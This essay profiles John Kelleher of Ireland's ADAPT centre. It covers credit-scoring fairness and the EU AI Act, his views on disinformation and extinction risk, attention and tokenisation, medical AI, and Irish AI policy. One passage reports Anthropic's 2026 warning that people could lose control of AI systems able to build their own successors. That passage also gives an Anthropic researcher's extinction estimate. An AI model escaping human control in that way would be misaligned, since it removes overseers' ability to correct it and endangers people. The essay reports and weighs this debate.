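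Credit scoring counts as "high-risk" under the Act. Developers of such systems must check their training data for bias and make human oversight possible, and people affected by a decision can ask what part the system played. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and national governments both backed moving the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

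### What the chapter leaves out

The chapter covers a lot for a short introduction. It explains that discrimination can result from ordinary modelling as well as from bad intentions, and it discusses technical and legal protections together. Its largest gap is its treatment of what counts as fair.

Suppose a bank has two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 40 would default, and in group B, 20 would. In both groups, the bank's model catches 75% of the defaulters, and 60% of the people it flags as risky really would default. That sounds even-handed, but the results for people who would have repaid are very different:

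| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 40 | 20 |
| Defaulters flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Everyone flagged | 50 | 25 |
| Good payers wrongly flagged | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |

A good payer in group A is more than twice as likely to be wrongly denied a loan. A somewhat better model alone can't fix this. As long as the groups default at different rates and the model makes errors, the bank can't equalise all three measures at once, so someone has to decide which matters most.

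Researchers had proved results of this kind by 2017, after the news organisation ProPublica said that COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica pointed out that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants at a higher rate, while its maker replied that the scores meant the same thing for both groups. Kelleher and Tierney cite a 2015 article on risk scores in sentencing, but neither ProPublica's investigation nor the proofs. A reader could therefore conclude that cleaner data would be enough to make a model fair.

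The chapter's other main omission is harm from generated text, which few people were thinking about in 2018. Profiling models make predictions about people that are used to choose ads or refuse loans, while a chatbot can produce a false accusation against a real person and present it as fact. In 2025 a Norwegian man complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had described him as the murderer of two of his children. Language models can also repeat personal details from their training text. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

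The old principles apply to such cases, but not easily. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, yet a developer can't correct a false statement in a language model the way a bank corrects a line in a customer's file. The principle that organisations should say why they are collecting data is even harder to apply when a developer gathers text from across the internet to train a model that can be used for almost any purpose.

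## What has Kelleher said in public about AI and large language models?

Kelleher has spoken mostly about disinformation, the data that language models learn from, medicine, and how Ireland should organise its AI policy. He has said very little about human extinction. In a June 2023 podcast, he did not see AI as a likely threat to humanity, and no later statement shows a change of mind. Most of his public comments date from 2023 to 2025. Few are on record from 2026, although the debate about AI risk intensified that year.

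### Extinction and disinformation

Kelleher appeared on ADAPT's podcast *HumanAIse* with Vincent Wade, one of ADAPT's founders, while he was still at Maynooth University. According to the summary that ADAPT (2023) published on 28 June, Kelleher did "not necessarily" see AI as a threat to humanity. He was more concerned about AI as an "accelerator" for people who want to produce disinformation, and was most excited by research on tools to stop disinformation from spreading. The summary is in ADAPT's words, and Kelleher may have been more or less cautious. ADAPT's *Prof Vinny Wade & Prof John Kelleher* (2023), a page for what appears to be the same episode, lists a segment of just under six minutes on "existential threat and current concerns".

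There is a good case for this ranking. Disinformation needs no further breakthrough, because some people already want to deceive others and a language model can write a hundred versions of a false story for almost nothing. For AI to cause extinction, systems would have to act independently for long periods, pursue aims that conflict with people's, and defeat every attempt to stop them. Nobody has seen this happen, and any figure for its probability is a personal judgement with no track record behind it. Researchers can also test measures against disinformation now, whereas it is hard to test a defence against a system that doesn't exist yet.

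Ireland soon had an example of the harm Kelleher was worried about, when a deepfake video during the 2025 presidential election falsely showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. Trinity College Dublin reports that it drew tens of thousands of views on Facebook before Meta removed it. The video shows how easily such material spreads, but since Connolly won, it isn't evidence that a deepfake can change a result.

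The best reply is that an unlikely threat can deserve more attention than a common one. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average, before counting anyone not yet born. This argument works only if there is some reason to believe the 1% figure. But the evidence has changed since 2023, when the podcast was about a chatbot that wrote fluently but often got its facts wrong.

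On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that people could lose control of AI systems that become fully capable of building their own successors. The Dialog's *Catholic expert commends Anthropic for global call to slow down AI* describes the warning as a call for a slowdown. By then Claude was doing about 80% of the coding on Anthropic's own platform, according to the Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*. In September the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, so the estimate is about future systems.

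Abeba Birhane, who runs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity and is also a researcher at ADAPT, rejected Anthropic's warning. Birhane told the Irish Examiner that there was "no substantial evidence" for the autonomy Anthropic described, because human experts still have to check what the models produce. Birhane also saw the warning as a way for a company to shift responsibility from its designers to its software. The point about responsibility is strong whatever the size of the risk, but the point about human checking is weaker, because Anthropic was warning about what could happen if the checking stopped being necessary. A company gains from making its product sound powerful, and Anthropic gives up little by supporting a pause that it says would be pointless unless every competitor joined, but its warning could still be correct.

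Kelleher's concern about disinformation has therefore held up well. His doubt about the risk of extinction was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now, when models do much of the work of building new models. That doesn't show that extinction is likely, but it removes one reason for thinking it a remote possibility.

He hasn't publicly revisited his 2023 position. As ADAPT's new director he recorded another podcast, for which ADAPT lists "mitigating the harms of AI" among the topics. In the foreword to an ADAPT report on the centre's work, he wrote about making "forward-looking choices today about how AI evolves and is regulated". While introducing a visiting lecture, he also welcomed a partnership between Trinity and the University of Pittsburgh on AI safety and governance. "Safety" can refer to extinction risk, but TechBuzz Ireland's *Ireland's Age-Friendly AI Training Programme Launches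 in Cavan* describes the lecture as being about disinformation. All of this fits his 2023 position.

### How language models work and what they learn from

Kelleher opened the 2023 podcast by explaining what a language model is and how developers train one. In *Pioneering AI*, a December 2024 interview with *Pulse*, the newsletter of Trinity's School of Medicine, he says that early in his career he studied how knowledge is represented where language meets perception, and what part attention and memory play. He sees the same questions in how today's systems represent information and distribute attention across it when they make a decision.

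"Attention" is also the name of a calculation in transformer models. Take the sentence "The box was open, so the robot put the ball in it." To process "it", the model gives each earlier word a score for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a word = *e*^(its score) ÷ the sum of *e*^(score) over all the words

Suppose "box" scores 2, "ball" scores 1 and "robot" scores 0, with the other words left out. The weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The model mixes its numerical descriptions of the three words in those proportions, so its description of "it" now comes mostly from "box". A robot in Kelleher's early work had to solve a similar problem when someone asked for the ball near the box.

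It is hard to explain a model's answer from these weights alone, because a large model repeats the calculation many times in each layer, and later layers combine information that earlier layers have already mixed. A high weight shows that the model used information from a word at one step, but the word may not have decided the answer.

Kelleher and Wade both said on a podcast in 2023 that developers should be open about what their models learn from, and that users should be aware of possible bias. The concern follows from the problem of sample bias. A shop can at least find out which customers its records are missing, but someone using a chatbot can't find out what its training text is missing unless the developer discloses what was in it.

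Work on the subject continues at ADAPT. In December 2026, ADAPT shortlisted Harsh Pandit for its researcher of the year award for work on whether developers are transparent about training data and comply with the EU's AI Act.

Wade, not Kelleher, discussed fabricated facts in the models' output, giving the example of asking for a biography of a well-known person and getting one with convincing errors. Kelleher closed by discussing education. He wanted to help policymakers set rules for how schools and universities use AI and manage the data involved.

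His own research is partly about building language models that need less energy and data. ADAPT's *Prof John D. Kelleher* gives sustainability and usefulness in "low-resource contexts" as the reasons. A low-resource language, such as Irish, has little digital text for a model to learn from, and extra computing power can't make up for that shortage.

Part of the problem arises before training starts. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. Developers usually choose the tokens by finding the most common strings of letters in a large collection of text. If most of that text is English, common English words stay whole and Irish words break into fragments. If an Irish sentence takes twice as many tokens as its English translation, the model needs at least twice as much computation to process it, and about four times as much for the attention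 step, which compares every token with every earlier one. Better ways of dividing up text can therefore save energy and help speakers of smaller languages.

### Medicine

When *Pulse* asked Kelleher to name the most transformative recent development in AI for health care, he described several instead of choosing one. He said language models can help with clinical documentation and collect patients' own reports of how they are doing, which used to be hard to gather on a large scale. He also said AI can generate artificial data sets for research. He found it "particularly transformative" that newer systems can combine text with images and follow a patient over time, because doctors could use such systems to tailor treatment to the individual.

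He added that these gains depend on solving substantial problems, including ethical ones. ADAPT (2024) reports that he also called for regulation and closer work between disciplines. Earlier in the interview, he said that in safety-sensitive settings it is "vital" to understand which factors led a system to a particular output. If a model writing a clinical note adds a symptom the patient never mentioned, the next doctor may treat it as fact, because the fluent wording doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

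Synthetic data also need more caution than the short description in the interview suggests. A program learns the patterns in real patients' records and generates records of people who don't exist. Researchers can share these more freely, but the program can overfit like any other model. If only three patients in a hospital's records have a rare disease, it may produce a near copy of one patient's record. Differential privacy can limit that risk but reduces accuracy, and the loss matters most for rare diseases, which have the fewest records.

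Kelleher's inaugural lecture at Trinity in November 2025 was about how models should handle age when they predict strokes and patients' recovery. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Professor John Kelleher delivers inaugural lecture as Chair of Computer Science* (2025), he started with weighted sums and neural networks and worked up to the difficulty of building risk models that doctors can interpret. He argued that age is often the dominant factor in predicting cardiovascular risk and one of the most misunderstood.

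For example, a model that predicted strokes from age alone would look fairly good when tested on adults between 30 and 90, because most strokes happen to older people. But it would be useless among 50-year-olds, since it would give them all the same risk and couldn't pick out those with dangerously high blood pressure. A model with more inputs can have a milder form of the same fault if age outweighs everything else, and this won't show in its overall score.

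Kelleher's lecture pointed to hierarchical models as one way to make predictions better and fairer for patients of all ages. In statistics, a hierarchical model usually estimates an effect separately for each group while letting the groups inform one another. Suppose researchers want to know how strongly blood pressure affects stroke risk, and have records of 2,000 patients over 70 but only 20 under 45. If they fit one model to everybody, the older patients will determine the answer. If they fit a separate model to the 20 younger patients, it will probably overfit. A hierarchical model compromises:

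group estimate = *w* × (the group's own result) + (1 − *w*) × (the overall result), where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

*n* is the number of patients in the group, and *k* is larger when individual results are noisy or the groups resemble one another. If *k* is 80, 96% of the older group's estimate comes from its own data, compared with 20% of the younger group's, and the rest is borrowed. As more young patients join the study, their estimate relies more on their own data. The method is fairly easy to explain to a doctor, which suits Kelleher's emphasis on knowing where an output comes from.

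### The National AI Leadership Forum

Kelleher's longest public statement on policy is an opinion piece from 22 October 2025. It is about a meeting that ADAPT organised a month earlier with its sister centre, Insight, and with the law firm William Fry. Trinity College Dublin's *National AI Leadership Forum unites sectors to secure Ireland's AI future* reports more than 100 guests from 70 organisations. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

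Kelleher (2025) argues in *Creating a National AI Leadership Forum* that Ireland can lead in AI "not through scale, but through integrity, agility, and imagination". He writes that a small country can coordinate quickly and that Ireland is already strong in education, health care and language technology. He wants training for workers, AI literacy at every level of education, and attention to older people. He also supports trials in public services that use synthetic or fictional data, so that mistakes harm nobody. Such trials are a sensible first step, but fictional applicants behave as their designers expect, so a public body would still need to test carefully with real ones. Kelleher admits that "we don't yet have all the answers" and that the rules will have to keep changing.

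The piece accompanied ADAPT's *National AI Leadership Forum Report* (2025), which ends with twelve proposed actions. They had considerable support at the meeting but not necessarily everyone's agreement:

1. Speed up the creation of a National AI Office to coordinate the EU's AI Act, public engagement and a national "sandbox", where developers can test systems under a regulator's supervision.
2. Fund a national programme for research, computing power and innovation.
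3. Maintain one public website covering responsibilities, funding, guidance and training.
4. Set up an observatory to publish regular evidence on AI's use, skills, jobs and public attitudes.
5. Use a global AI summit in 2026 to formalise international cooperation.
6. Accredit AI courses and introduce voluntary quality marks for tools and training.
7. Choose a few public-sector projects, evaluate them independently and label them "assisted by AI".
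8. Publish a register of the AI systems that public bodies use, linked to a national register of AI risks.
9. Renew investment in advanced research training.
10. Create an "AI Skills Gateway" with short courses for particular jobs and provision for older people.
11. Run sandboxes for particular sectors, including culture and language.
12. Build shared facilities for testing AI, with common data sets and measures.

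Several of these address specific gaps. Participants knew of only one Irish hospital using AI to read medical images, although the makers of such tools report very high accuracy. Ireland doesn't measure digital skills among people over 75. A training scheme had ended after producing at least 600 PhD graduates in AI-related fields.

Ireland has clearly carried out the first action. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) announced the new office and its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, on 30 July 2026, nine days after the president signed the law that created it. But the Forum deserves little credit for this, because nine days before it met, the Department (2025) had already promised an office by 2 August 2026. Participants had asked for the office to be running well before July, so the government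 kept to its own timetable.

The government had also confirmed a global summit for October 2026 by the time the Forum's report came out. There has been partial progress on research funding. Rinn AI has €122 million from Research Ireland, but it succeeds two existing centres, so total funding may not have increased.

It is less clear how far the other actions have progressed. William Fry's *Ireland Publishes New National Digital And AI Strategy* (2026) counts 90 deliverables in the national strategy of February 2026, which has public services as one of its seven policy areas. Any overlap with the Forum's list would be weak evidence of influence, because others were making proposals at the same time. For example, a committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, published 85 recommendations in December 2025, according to William Fry's *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence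 Publishes 85 Recommendations*. The Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, announced a forum on AI's effects in the workplace on 14 October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about 'displacement' in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). This workplace forum could do some of what the Forum wanted from an observatory, but only if it publishes data regularly.

### Two sharper critics at ADAPT

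Birhane and Eileen Culloty, a Dublin City University academic and fellow ADAPT member, speak about generative AI much more bluntly than Kelleher does. Birhane told the Oireachtas committee that it is a "major threat" to truth, democracy and public trust, and that it produces convincing content "without any regard for truth or accuracy". Culloty told the same committee that the technology is "fundamentally unreliable". ADAPT (2026) reports that she compared the rush to adopt it with the light regulation of technology companies in the 1990s, and warned of similar long-term consequences.

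Kelleher shares their worry about disinformation, which he raised in 2023, but his proposals differ. He recommends better tools, training, careful trials and a well-run public office, all of which assume that Ireland should adopt AI and can do it well. Culloty questions the rush to adopt AI. Birhane mainly criticises the power of AI companies, which Kelleher doesn't discuss in his opinion piece. Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026) describes research led by Birhane's lab that identified 27 patterns in how the industry influences public debate and regulation.

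That research raises the question of whether technology companies influenced the Forum's proposals. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were on its list of participants, alongside the regulators who supervise them, and under the Chatham House Rule outsiders can't tell who made which proposals. But the list also includes the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the trade union SIPTU and Birhane's own lab, and the proposed public register of government AI systems would hardly benefit the industry.

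Some of the difference in tone probably comes from Kelleher's job. He runs a centre that depends on public money and industry partners, and he has to keep ministers, companies and critics talking to one another. At ADAPT's annual conference in October 2025 he spoke of "trustworthy pathways for AI adoption" (Trinity College Dublin, *Ireland's strengths as a European leader in AI*, 2025). He rarely sounds like the critics, but the centre has given them a platform under his leadership. At the conference that day, Birhane discussed the dangers of AI agents with Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and Culloty spoke on a panel about digital threats to Europe. ADAPT gave Culloty its award for public engagement in December 2026.

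He is also more upbeat about AI than some researchers outside ADAPT. Barry O'Sullivan, Insight's founding director, told a business audience in November 2025 that optimism about AI had turned into misplaced "over-hyping", according to University College Cork's *AI optimism has turned into an over-hyping of the technology* (2025). Two weeks earlier, Kelleher had called AI "transformational".
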